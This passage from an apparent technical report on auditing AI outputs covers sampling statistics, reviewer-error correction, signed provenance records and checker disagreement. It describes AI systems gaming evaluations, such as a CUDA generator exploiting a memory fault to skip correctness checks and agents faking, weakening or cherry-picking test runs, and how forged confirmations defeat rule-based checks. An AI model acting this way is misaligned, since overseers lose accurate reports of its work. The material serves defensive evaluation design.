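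The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The tests in METR's sample therefore seldom failed good patches, but they often passed ones that a maintainer would send back. Human contributors usually revise their patches after feedback, but the models had no chance to, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

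### The CUDA speed-ups that were too good

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than the standard PyTorch software (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana's staff had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and had thrown those measurements out, but they did not catch another trick it used.

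Outsiders tried to confirm the speed-ups Sakana had reported and failed. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that Sakana's system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana acknowledged the fault, apologised and promised a revised paper.

In that revision, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for such kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all tasks and 1.49 times once they removed the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. (The 1.49 is not a corrected value for the original claim, since both the system and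 the calculation had changed.)

Further review turned up more flaws in KernelBench. In a case study of Sakana's results, *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a general pattern in which kernels pass on the benchmark's inputs but fail on others of the kind they are supposed to support. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench ran the reference kernel first, so a generated program could reuse the reference's results. It also shows a kernel that KernelBench graded as correct even though one parallel thread could read a result before another had finished writing it. To find such cases, the reviewers had the model o3-mini look for possible flaws and write a test for each one. This is a sensible use of a model in review because a person can run the test instead of trusting the model's opinion.

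The people who caught Sakana's mistake looked at results that seemed too good, not at a random sample. This is an efficient way to find cheating, but it can't show how common cheating is. A wrong kernel with a reported speedup of only 10% would not attract the same attention.

### Why a checked proof still needs a reader

The proof checker Lean cannot check whether a formal statement captures the intended problem, so a person has to. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes a system for automated research in causal inference, lists several ways a formalisation with no gaps can fail expert review. A definition may be too narrow, an unproven step may have become an axiom, or a hypothesis may be impossible to satisfy. For example, a theorem about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever its conclusion, because no such numbers exist.

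The reviewer's job is to compare texts. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an AI agent checks that the original theorem, the version in the project's plan and the Lean statement all have the same hypotheses, quantifiers, definitions and conclusion. It does this before the main work of proving begins, because every lemma proved for the wrong theorem is wasted. A human reviewer can check the same four things.

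But an early check isn't enough if the statement can change later. The system in *Paper2Lean* (2026) translates research papers into Lean and may revise a statement while looking for a proof, so its developers reviewed the statements after every proof was complete. Four experts in mathematical optimisation each reviewed five papers and then re-examined five that a colleague had reviewed. Across the 20 papers they found 21 discrepancies with the source, all in Lean code that compiled with no missing proofs.

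A formalisation can exactly reproduce a problem whose original wording is ambiguous or false, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a separate category for such problems. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems, such as Tom Bloom, should first confirm the statement. Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it was for the version without that hypothesis, which is easier and follows from a known result.

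Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdos* is a benchmark that uses this division of labour. Models must prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean, and a proof checker checks their proofs. For 17 problems without a formal statement, Epoch AI generated one automatically, and Bloom reviewed each to check that it matched the original problem. This is a good use of the expert's time because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof and stays the same however many proofs the models submit.

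### How many outputs to check

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find no errors. If a share *p* of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. When reviewers find no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately this upper limit.

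| Error share to rule out | Checks needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row shows the limit of this method. If one error in a thousand outputs would be unacceptable, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

If reviewers do find errors, they need an interval around the estimate. In the running example, a typical sample of 65 from the 650 accepted outputs contains 8 wrong ones, or 12.3%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for samples of this size. With *p* now standing for the share found in the sample, *n* for the number of checks and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

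(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 8 errors in 65, this gives an interval of 6.4% to 22.5%. The textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 4.3% to 20.3%. It fails when reviewers find no errors, because the interval then has zero width.

So 65 checks are enough to show that something is wrong, but the faulty share of accepted outputs could still be anywhere from one in 16 to more than one in five. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many checks, and estimating the share to within 3 percentage points would take about 460.

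Estimating the verifier's false-accept rate takes even more checking, because only wrong outputs count towards it. Rajput and colleagues had 300 answers from each student model in the cascade described earlier, but only about 70 to 170 of each 300 were wrong. Their estimate of 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter student therefore has a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 0.66, even though they labelled the answers with an answer key.

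All these intervals hold only for the generator that produced the sample, so developers who change or retrain it need new labels.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly flag 5% of correct ones. If they read all 650 accepted outputs in the running example, they flag 64 of the 80 wrong ones and about 28 of the 570 correct ones. The apparent error share is then 14.2%. Write *a* for the apparent share, *s* for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and *u* for the share of correct outputs they wrongly flag. Then

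true share = (*a* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*) = (0.142 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12.3%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is small here because missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel, but it matters much more when errors are rare. With the better generator from the first section, only 2.3% of accepted outputs are wrong, but the same reviewers would flag 6.7%, mostly false alarms. Rechecking every flagged output removes many of the false alarms but doesn't find the errors that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the 1% bound from 300 clean checks therefore rises to about 1.2%.

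The correction also widens the interval. Suppose reviewers flag 37 outputs in a sample of 260, which is again 14.2%. The Wilson interval for the apparent share is 10.5% to 19.0%. Applying the formula to both ends gives 7.3% to 18.7%, even with *s* and *u* treated as known exactly. If the false-alarm rate were 8% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would drop from 12.3% to 8.7%.

To measure *s* and *u*, the organisers can slip in outputs they already know to be correct or incorrect. They need many of these. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 of 100 outputs known to be correct, the interval for *u* still runs from about 2% to 11%. The planted errors should resemble the ones that get past the verifier, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. Errors that the verifier accepted in the past, found through user complaints or earlier audits, are better than invented ones.

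METR did something similar with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Its maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They rated most of the rest as nearly ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by this 68%, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

This calculation applies the formula above to acceptances instead of flags, and assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad patches, the adjusted score is (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from a sample of 47 human patches, which gives an interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Even if maintainers never accept a bad patch, the adjusted score could be anywhere from 43% to 63% across that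 interval. The maintainers' score is still well below the tests' score, but the size of the gap depends on this small human sample.

Double labelling is another way to estimate what reviewers miss. Suppose two people each read all 650 outputs, each finds 64 real errors, and 51 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught 51 of the 64 errors the first one found, or about 80%. If they work independently, the second reviewer's 64 errors are also about 80% of the total, which gives an estimate of 64/0.80 = 80. But two reviewers often miss the same subtle errors. If there are 80 errors and both reviewers find the same 64, the estimate is 64, and the 16 they both missed are not counted. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified survived three expert reviews, so agreement alone is not a reliable sign that reviewers have found every error.

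Fatigue makes these rates change during a review. If the reviewers' catch rate drops from 80% to 60% by late afternoon, the apparent error share falls from 14.2% to 11.8%, and the pipeline can seem to improve even though its outputs haven't changed. Spreading the planted outputs over the whole session would reveal the drop, and shuffling the order would keep the drop from affecting only one type of task. Short sessions are the obvious remedy, though neither OpenAI nor METR published accuracy by time of day.

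### Getting more from each label

With a simple random sample, most of the outputs reviewers label are probably fine. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, or strata, samples each at its own rate, and weights the results by group size.

Suppose the log shows that 500 of the 650 accepted outputs passed within two attempts and 150 took longer. Unknown to the reviewers, 4% of the quick group and 40% of the slow group are wrong, which makes 20 + 60 = 80 errors. With 65 labels to spend, the most efficient split is about 37 for the quick group and 28 for the slow one. The estimate is

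(500/650) × quick share + (150/650) × slow share.

This estimate has a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for a simple random sample of 65. A simple random sample would need about 100 labels to match that 6.4-point margin. The weights are essential because the 65 labelled outputs would contain about 13 errors, and the unweighted error rate, 13 out of 65, would be a misleading 20%.

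Nobody knows each group's error share in advance, so reviewers can start with a small sample from each group and then shift their effort toward the groups with more errors. They should still keep sampling every group. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, reviewers examined only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they couldn't measure what it had missed.

Another way to stretch the labels is to have a model judge every output and use human labels to correct its mistakes. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, it has two parts:

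error share = (share that the model marks wrong among all outputs) + (average of human label minus model label in the reviewed sample),

where a label is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one.

Suppose a judging model marks 100 of the 650 accepted outputs, or 15.4%, as wrong. People check a random sample of 65 and find 8 errors. In that sample, the model marked 6 of the 8 errors and 4 correct outputs as wrong, for a total of 10. It therefore overcounted errors by 2 in 65, or 3.1 percentage points, and subtracting this from 15.4% gives a corrected estimate of 12.3%.

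The human sample measures the model's bias, so the bias cancels out on average. The more often the model agrees with people, the more precision the method adds. In this example, the margin of error shrinks only from 8.0 to about 7.3 points. If the model caught 72 of the 80 errors and wrongly marked only 10 correct outputs as errors, the margin would be about 4 points, as good as roughly 250 human labels.

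If the original verifier is used as the judging model, it marks none of the 650 outputs as wrong, because it has already accepted them all. The correction then equals the share that reviewers marked wrong, and the result is the same as without a model. A model that misses most of the same errors as the verifier does little better. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so reviewers' mistakes affect the result and need the correction for reviewer error described above. Reviewers must label each output before seeing the model's judgement, or the labels will agree because the model influenced the reviewers.

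### When output grows faster than review

Many organisations require a person to review and approve each change before it goes in, which becomes hard to sustain when AI tools multiply the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

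The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

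The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from about two-fifths to a fifth, but the total grew so much that the number with a comment rose by perhaps two-thirds, so people were not reviewing less overall. The number without a comment roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of these silent approvals followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

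He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are somewhat reassuring, but both measures miss faults that people don't notice soon. He and colleagues also caution that they studied a single company with generous budgets for AI tools.

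*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how many pull requests in 224 organisations' open-source AI repositories had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate stayed near 80% for changes with no sign of AI use and was typically about 8 points lower for AI-written changes, though the gap disappeared when every contributor got equal weight. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated output, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already received less review before they had agents, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

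Developers have tried using AI to keep up with the volume of code to review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The survey gives no evidence that this solves the volume problem. Relying on AI also makes the human label less independent, because a reviewer who learns what a change does from an AI summary may repeat the summary's mistakes.

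A random audit avoids much of the volume problem because its precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of outputs. Three hundred checks that find no errors support the same 1% upper bound on the error rate for 10,000 pull requests as for a million. But the audit only measures errors and doesn't remove those outside the sample. He and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also set targets for the amount and depth of review, decide in advance which changes can go in without a human reviewer, and track the code that people no longer read.

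Even an audit of 300 pull requests would take as many reviews as 100 median reviewers at the company wrote in a month, at three commented reviews each. It would cover only about 4% of the roughly 7,000 pull requests the company averaged each month over the study. A team could instead check 65 a month and pool five months of labels, as long as the generator stayed much the same. At this company, three new frontier models arrived between September 2025 and February 2026, so a five-month pool would have mixed the work of several generators.

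## Provenance: checking where an output and its evidence came from

Provenance is the record of an output's origin and the steps that produced it. Reviewers can read only a sample of what a busy pipeline produces, but a program can check the provenance of every output. This helps catch outputs that were accepted for a bad reason, for example because an agent never ran the tests or ran them on different code, but not answers that are wrong even though every step went as planned.

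### What a provenance record holds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built, and its format also suits AI pipelines. A record lists the file the build produced, the settings the user supplied, the other files the build fetched, the platform that ran it, an identifier for the run, and its start and finish times, and can link to logs. For an AI agent's output, the same fields can hold the exact model version, the prompt, the tools the agent ran and the software environment they ran in.

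The record identifies files by their hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. With SHA-256, a common method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. So anyone who has the hash of the tested code can hash the code they received and compare the two to see whether the code is the same.

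If somebody replaces both a file and its hash, the hash alone won't reveal the change. A digital signature will, as long as the forger lacks the signing key. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the record hasn't changed since.

Hashes can also link a chain of evidence. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) does this for hardware benchmarks. Each summary statistic lists the hashes of the measurements behind it, each published number gives the hash of its statistic, and a root record lists the published numbers. If someone alters a measurement, its hash no longer matches the one listed in the statistic. Updating that listed hash changes the statistic's own hash, so every record above it, up to the root, must change too. A forger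 could still rebuild the chain with a new root, so an auditor needs a copy of the old root from a place the forger can't change. Alpay and Başaran printed the start of theirs in the paper.

Two standards, in-toto and SLSA, cover most of this for software. The in-toto standard defines a general format for signed statements about software and a set of record types. One type is SLSA's provenance record. Another is for test results, with fields for the overall result, the configuration and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. For photographs, video and documents, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025). Its records, called Content Credentials, are cryptographically bound to the files they describe.

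### An agent's claim that the tests passed

Suppose a coding agent has changed a program and claims that all 400 tests pass. If that is true, another system will merge the change.

The agent's own message is the weakest evidence. The agent may have run only some of the tests, run them before its last edit or not run them at all, and its message could be the same in every case.

A log of the test run is better for catching careless mistakes, because it might list only 380 of the 400 tests or have a timestamp from before the last edit. But an agent that can write to the log can also change it or make it up. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero, and such a log would reach only Level 1, which helps to prevent mistakes but is "trivial to bypass or forge".

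The best of the three is a signed record from a separate runner, a service that the agent can call but not control. It could work like this:

1. The agent submits the hash of one fixed version of the code.
2. The runner fetches that version into a clean environment and takes the tests from a place where the agent can't write.
3. It runs the tests and records the hashes of the code and the tests, each test's result and the time.
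4. It signs the record with a key that the agent can't read.
5. The merging system checks the signature, compares the hash of the tests with the expected one, and merges exactly the version named in the record.

The order of the first two steps matters. If the runner tested whatever version was newest, the agent could add a change after the run, and the merging system might use the record to approve untested code.

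| What could be wrong | Agent's message | Log the agent can edit | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped some tests by mistake | Possible | Usually visible | Ruled out |
| The agent invented the run | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The tests ran on different code | Possible | Visible unless the agent edited the log | Ruled out |
| The agent weakened the tests | Possible | Possible | Ruled out by the hash of the tests |
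| The tested code changed its own result | Possible | Possible | Possible unless a separate process does the marking |
| The tests miss the bug | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The fifth row is easy to overlook. Tests often run in the same process as the code they test, so that code may be able to turn a failure into a pass. The runner then puts a valid signature on a false result. The exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving anything relied on a weakness of this kind. SLSA recommends that platforms document which fields of a record come unchecked from the user's own process. A safer runner gives the code only the inputs, collects its outputs, and compares them with the expected answers in a separate process that the code can't reach.

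An agent can also run the tests many times and show only the best run. Suppose an unreliable test passes faulty code 10% of the time. With 20 runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the record of that pass is genuine. The merging system could detect this only if the runner kept a list of all its runs, including the failures, and the agent could not delete entries.

### Fresh values and outside callbacks

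The signed record is stronger than the log because the agent can't write the decisive evidence. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, measured how much this matters in a pipeline that looks for security holes in web services. The pipeline tries an attack on a service and reports the hole as "confirmed by observation" if a fixed rule finds certain signs in the response. But somebody who controls part of the response may be able to put those signs there when no hole exists.

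Fujiyama and Shamim could forge a confirmation for 9 of the pipeline's 15 rules. A rule was forgeable if text from the attacker reached it and the attacker could know what the rule matched. Adding more conditions to a rule didn't reliably protect it. One rule that used 14 fixed values withstood the attack, while another that used a single threshold didn't.

They then used this criterion to predict which of 16 other rules they could forge, and hashed the predictions before writing any attack, so that later changes would show. After one prediction failed, they gave the attacker an extra ability. All 16 predictions were right in the end, but only 13 were right for the kind of attacker they had first specified. They also scored 10,925 rules from a public collection and forged 10,325 of the 10,340 they had predicted to be forgeable, working from the rules' specifications instead of live systems.

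Fujiyama and Shamim compared a language model, a fixed rule, and a combination of the two with an "anchored" policy, which relies on evidence that the attacker can't write. Many developers would expect the language model to be easier to fool than the fixed rule, or would combine the two for safety.

| Check | Attacks that produced a false confirmation | Real findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 97% | 100% |
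| Majority vote of six model judges | 6% | 55% |
| Rule first, then judges | 99% | 100% |
| Anchored policy | 0% | 18% |

The rule's 100% in the last column means little, because the "real findings" are those the pipeline's own rules had confirmed. The hybrid did worst against attacks because it confirms a finding when either part does, so an attacker only has to fool the weaker part.

The 6% for the judges is probably too favourable because it comes from a fixed list of attacks. One judge that those attacks almost never fooled was fooled in 8 of 12 cases when the researchers searched for an attack suited to each case. However, the attacker had to control much more of the response to fool a judge, typically about half of it, compared with 2% for the rule.

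The anchored policy uses three kinds of evidence that an outside attacker can't write:

- A fresh per-run value is a random string that the tester creates for a single run and that reaches the relevant part of the response only if the hole exists. The attacker can't prepare it in advance or copy it from an earlier run.
- An outside callback is a message from the tested service to a machine that the tester controls. The rule checks whether the message arrived and ignores the text of the response.
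- In a read-back, the tester tries to change some stored data and then checks through a separate request whether the service saved the change.

The policy confirms a finding if one of these anchors fires or if at least two ordinary rules agree. The second route is less secure, because an attacker may be able to satisfy both rules. Fujiyama and Shamim could satisfy all three conditions of one rule in every case by controlling three fields of the response.

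The policy confirmed only 18% of the real findings because each of them had triggered just one rule. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore added a third verdict, "escalate", which sends unresolved findings to a person. The policy then missed no real findings and still produced no false confirmations. Their figures imply that 82% of the real findings would also go to an analyst, although they write that escalation takes up analysts' time only during an attack. An attacker could also keep analysts busy on purpose, since 97% of the attacked evidence led to an escalation.

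All of this assumes that the attacker is a third party. If the tested host itself is hostile, the anchors fail, because the test gives the host both the fresh value and the callback address. The host can then repeat the value and send a message to the address whether or not the vulnerability exists. In the public collection, a hostile host could forge another 569 rules, leaving none that it could not forge.

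Code from an AI generator is in the same position as the hostile host. If a runner passes a random string through the code and gets it back, this shows that the code ran during this test and nobody replayed an old result, but the code could still be wrong. To check correctness, the tester needs fresh inputs whose right answers are known only outside the code, such as the secret random probes discussed under held-out tests.

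The percentages may not carry over to other pipelines, because about 84% of the evidence came from one application and all the judges compared were open models with at most 16 billion parameters. Shamim works for the company that develops the pipeline, but the paper is unlikely to be promotional, since it reports many of the pipeline's faults. The criterion is more general than the percentages, and developers can apply it by reading the source code of their own checks.

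### A certificate for each fact

An agent's action often depends on several facts from different sources. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies agents that read web pages and screenshots and then click, type or send messages. If the model misidentifies a page as belonging to the user's bank, that error can lead it to make a payment, even without a malicious instruction.

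In their design, the model's text never counts as evidence. Each type of action has a list of facts that must hold. For an email, these are a trusted recipient, text the user intended and a permitted attachment. Separate programs look for the facts in the page's code, the text visible in the screenshot and the accessibility tree, a description of the page meant for screen readers. When a program finds support for a fact, it issues a certificate with eight fields: the type of fact, its value, its place on the screen, its source, the program that checked it, a confidence score, the time and a trust label.

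A fixed gate then allows the action only if every fact on the list has an adequate certificate. It prompts the user if some evidence is missing but the action is reversible, and it blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it.

Suppose the text-recognition program reads "Pay Vendor A" on the screen with a confidence of 0.93. It certifies that the words are there but labels them untrusted, because anyone who can write to the page could have put them there, and even a perfect reading doesn't make them an instruction from the user.

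Several programs may issue certificates about where the same piece of content came from. The gate accepts the content only if at least one certificate labels its origin trusted and none labels it untrusted. A program that issues no certificate doesn't affect the decision, so an attacker can avoid an untrusted label by keeping the program that would issue it from detecting the content.

Zhang and colleagues also give a bound on how often this combination goes wrong. Let *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ be the false-accept rates of the *m* programs that give evidence on a fact. If their errors are independent, then

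combined false-accept rate ≤ *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ.

If two programs accept 10% and 20% of unsupported facts and their errors are independent, both will accept at most 2% of unsupported facts. If their errors are not independent, the combined rate could be as high as 10%, because the second program might accept every unsupported fact that the first accepts. If only one program gives evidence, the bound is that program's own rate.

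The paper assumes pairwise independence, meaning that any two programs err independently. This is enough for two programs but not for three. Suppose programs A and B each toss a separate fair coin to decide whether to accept a false claim, and C accepts it whenever A and B give the same verdict. Each program accepts with probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8, but all three programs accept with probability 1/4, because C always accepts when A and B both do. The bound therefore requires the errors of all the programs to be mutually independent. The next section looks at how often checkers share mistakes.

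Before Zhang and colleagues fixed weaknesses in the checking programs, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did. In a separate test with 200 complete tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions, so the true rate of unsafe actions getting through is below about 2.7% with 95% confidence. When the gate used only one checking program, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through.

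Zhang and colleagues also attacked two programs at once. All 100 joint attacks succeeded against two unprotected programs, each of which the attack always fooled on its own, and none succeeded against protected programs, which it never fooled. They note that both results match the product bound, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. But a program that always or never fails is automatically independent of every other, so these experiments can't show whether the bound holds for programs that fail some of the time.

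### Origin and truth

A genuine record can document a wrong answer. C2PA says that a valid Content Credential shows that the provenance data is well-formed and that nobody has tampered with it, but does not show that the data is true. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, likewise says that C2PA does not detect deepfakes. A signed photograph can show a staged scene, and a signed test record can belong to a program with a bug that no test covers.

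Repeating a well-documented process doesn't show that its output is correct either. Alpay and Başaran introduced the same error into every run of a calculation on a graphics processor. The runs agreed perfectly, so comparing them didn't reveal the error. A mathematical check on the result itself detected it, because the discrepancy it measures rose from a normal 0.002 to 0.22.

In the running example, suppose all 650 accepted outputs have signed records, and 20 of the 80 accepted errors got through because an agent skipped a step or changed the tests. Checking the records removes those 20 and leaves 60 errors among 630 outputs, which lowers the error rate from 12.3% to 9.5%. The check can't catch the other 60 because their records are as good as those of the correct outputs.

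Provenance catches errors that a reader of the output could easily miss. If a required step has no signed record, the pipeline can treat the step as skipped. If someone has altered a test file or a result, its hash no longer matches the recorded one.

A list of the files an agent opened can also show that it read the reference solution and copied it. This only works if the list is complete, and SLSA requires no more than a best effort at listing what a build fetched, even at Level 3. The runner can rule out that an agent read the answer only if it blocks access to everything it doesn't record. Even then, the list wouldn't show whether the model had memorised the answer during training. A copied answer may still be correct, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do on a new task.

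Missing provenance is weaker evidence of a problem than a failed check. C2PA points out that people can modify a file with tools that don't update its credentials, so many authentic files have gaps in their history. A pipeline can require complete records for steps on its own machines, but requiring them for everything from outside would exclude a lot of good material.

### Who holds the signing key

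A signature shows which key signed a record, so the record is only as reliable as the people and systems that can use that key. At SLSA Level 2, a hosted platform signs the record, which protects it against changes after the build, but an attack during the build may still be easy. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep the signing key away from user-defined steps and to prevent one run from influencing another. An AI agent's code is one of those steps, so Level 3 is the right standard for a runner that tests it.

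Readers of a record must also check that the right party signed it. SLSA requires them to accept only particular pairs of signer and platform. GitHub, for example, can sign for its own build service but not for Google's. Without this rule, an agent could create its own key and sign records that readers would accept as valid.

If the generator can tamper with the recorder, the record is no more reliable than the agent's own message. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their system in which the model issued its own certificates, and every unsafe action in their test traces went through, just as with no protection. The generator doesn't need the signing key if it can change what the recorder reads. In another of their tests, attacks on the content of the data never got past the program that reads it, but attacks that removed or renamed the data's descriptive fields succeeded in 428 of 600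 cases. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker would need to have compromised the infrastructure to do this, but an agent with administrator rights over the test runner already has that kind of access.

Someone who steals the signing key can sign records of runs that never happened, with any date. Even after developers discover the theft, they can't tell genuine records from forged ones by their signatures. They have to replace the key and repeat the runs that matter. Older records remain usable if someone stored their hashes on another system before the theft, because a forged replacement wouldn't match the stored hash.

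Keeping the key from the agent is enough for a team that trusts its own runner, but a customer may not trust the team. Under SLSA, anyone reading a platform's records has to trust the people who run it, as well as its hardware and software. Alpay and Başaran designed their records for readers who don't trust the producer. The linked hashes expose later changes, but they can't show that the producer recorded a measurement honestly in the first place. Alpay and Başaran conclude that the record has to be combined with a hardware root of trust to protect against an attacker with privileged access to the machine. An example is a signing key that even the machine's owner can't extract from the chip that holds it.

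## Disagreement among models and checkers

A signed record can show that a test ran, but it can't reveal a bug that the test doesn't cover. A second model or a different kind of checker may reveal such a bug by giving a different result for the same task. Comparing results needs no answer key and, unlike human review, can cover every output. It works only to the extent that the models and checkers make different mistakes, and recent measurements show that they share mistakes far more often than chance would predict.

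### Comparing answers and comparing verdicts

One method compares answers from two or more generators. The pipeline sends the original request to each generator in a separate session, so that none has access to another's answer. A program then puts the answers into a common form, for example by converting 1/2 to 0.5, and flags every task on which they differ. Two correct programs seldom have the same text, so for code the pipeline runs the programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If a task has only one right answer, a mismatch proves that at least one answer is wrong. The method doesn't suit essays, designs or other tasks with many good answers.

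The other method compares several checkers' verdicts on a single answer:

1. Choose checkers that use different evidence, such as a test suite, a search of published sources and a model that reads the code.
2. Give each checker the original request and the output, but not the generator's explanation or any other checker's verdict.
3. Ask each model for a concrete flaw, such as an input on which the program fails, instead of a general rating.
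4. Record every verdict before combining them, and count a crash or a timeout as a rejection.
5. Flag the output if the verdicts differ.

The third step and the rule about crashes come from *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), which describes a software framework for organising such checks. It is harder for a model to invent a convincing flaw than to give a high rating, and a person can test the flaw.

Checkers have to work without seeing each other's verdicts, because a checker that reads an earlier approval may repeat it, and the pipeline would then count the same judgement twice. Some frameworks have models criticise each other's answers. This can uncover errors, but the pipeline should save each model's first verdict before the discussion starts.

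The judge should also come from a different model family than the generator. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied panels of models that choose between pairs of answers and found that judges from all four families tested favoured their own family's answers. Much of this preference was related to the probability the judge model assigned to the text, so hiding the author's name probably won't remove it.

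Comparing answers can reveal errors that comparing verdicts misses, because models can give different wrong answers, whereas two checkers that both accept a wrong output always agree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of those. Comparing all 37 answers would therefore have flagged the other 159, though it would probably have flagged many correctly answered questions too.

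### How much a second checker catches

In the running example, the verifier accepts 80 of the 400 wrong outputs. Suppose a second checker also accepts 20% of wrong outputs and 95% of correct ones. If the two err independently, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the wrong outputs, or 16 of the 400. The second checker then rejects 64 of the 80 wrong outputs that the verifier accepted.

The correlation *ρ* between their verdicts on wrong outputs is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they accept exactly the same wrong outputs. When both have false-accept rate *f*,

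share of wrong outputs that both accept = *f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

With a correlation of 0.3, about 8.8% of wrong outputs (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16), or 35, get past both the verifier and the second checker. The second checker therefore catches about 45 of the 80 wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. It accepts only 20% of all wrong outputs, but 44% of those that got past the verifier.

The second checker is still useful at a correlation of 0.3. If its verdicts on correct outputs are independent of the verifier's, it also rejects about 28 of the 570 correct ones. It therefore flags about 73 of the 650 accepted outputs, and 61% of those are wrong, compared with 12.3% in a random sample. Among the outputs it doesn't flag, 6.1% are still wrong. That figure would be 2.9% if the two erred independently.

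### Why later gates catch fewer errors

Some pipelines chain several checks, or gates, and release an answer only if every gate accepts it. In Aksu's simulation, two gates raise the share of correct answers from 55% to 98%, and four raise it to 99.9%. Gains this fast depend on the gates' errors being independent.

Jiangang Han, an independent researcher, worked out what happens when gates share mistakes in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a note from July 2026. In this theory, each wrong answer has its own chance *α* of passing a gate. An obvious slip in arithmetic might pass 5% of the time, while a subtle misreading of the question might pass 95% of the time. An answer with chance *α* passes *k* gates with probability *α*ᵏ. Write *m*ₖ for the average of *α*ᵏ over all wrong answers and *p* for the share of answers that are correct before any checking. If every gate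 accepts every correct answer, the share of released answers that are correct is

*r*ₖ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ).

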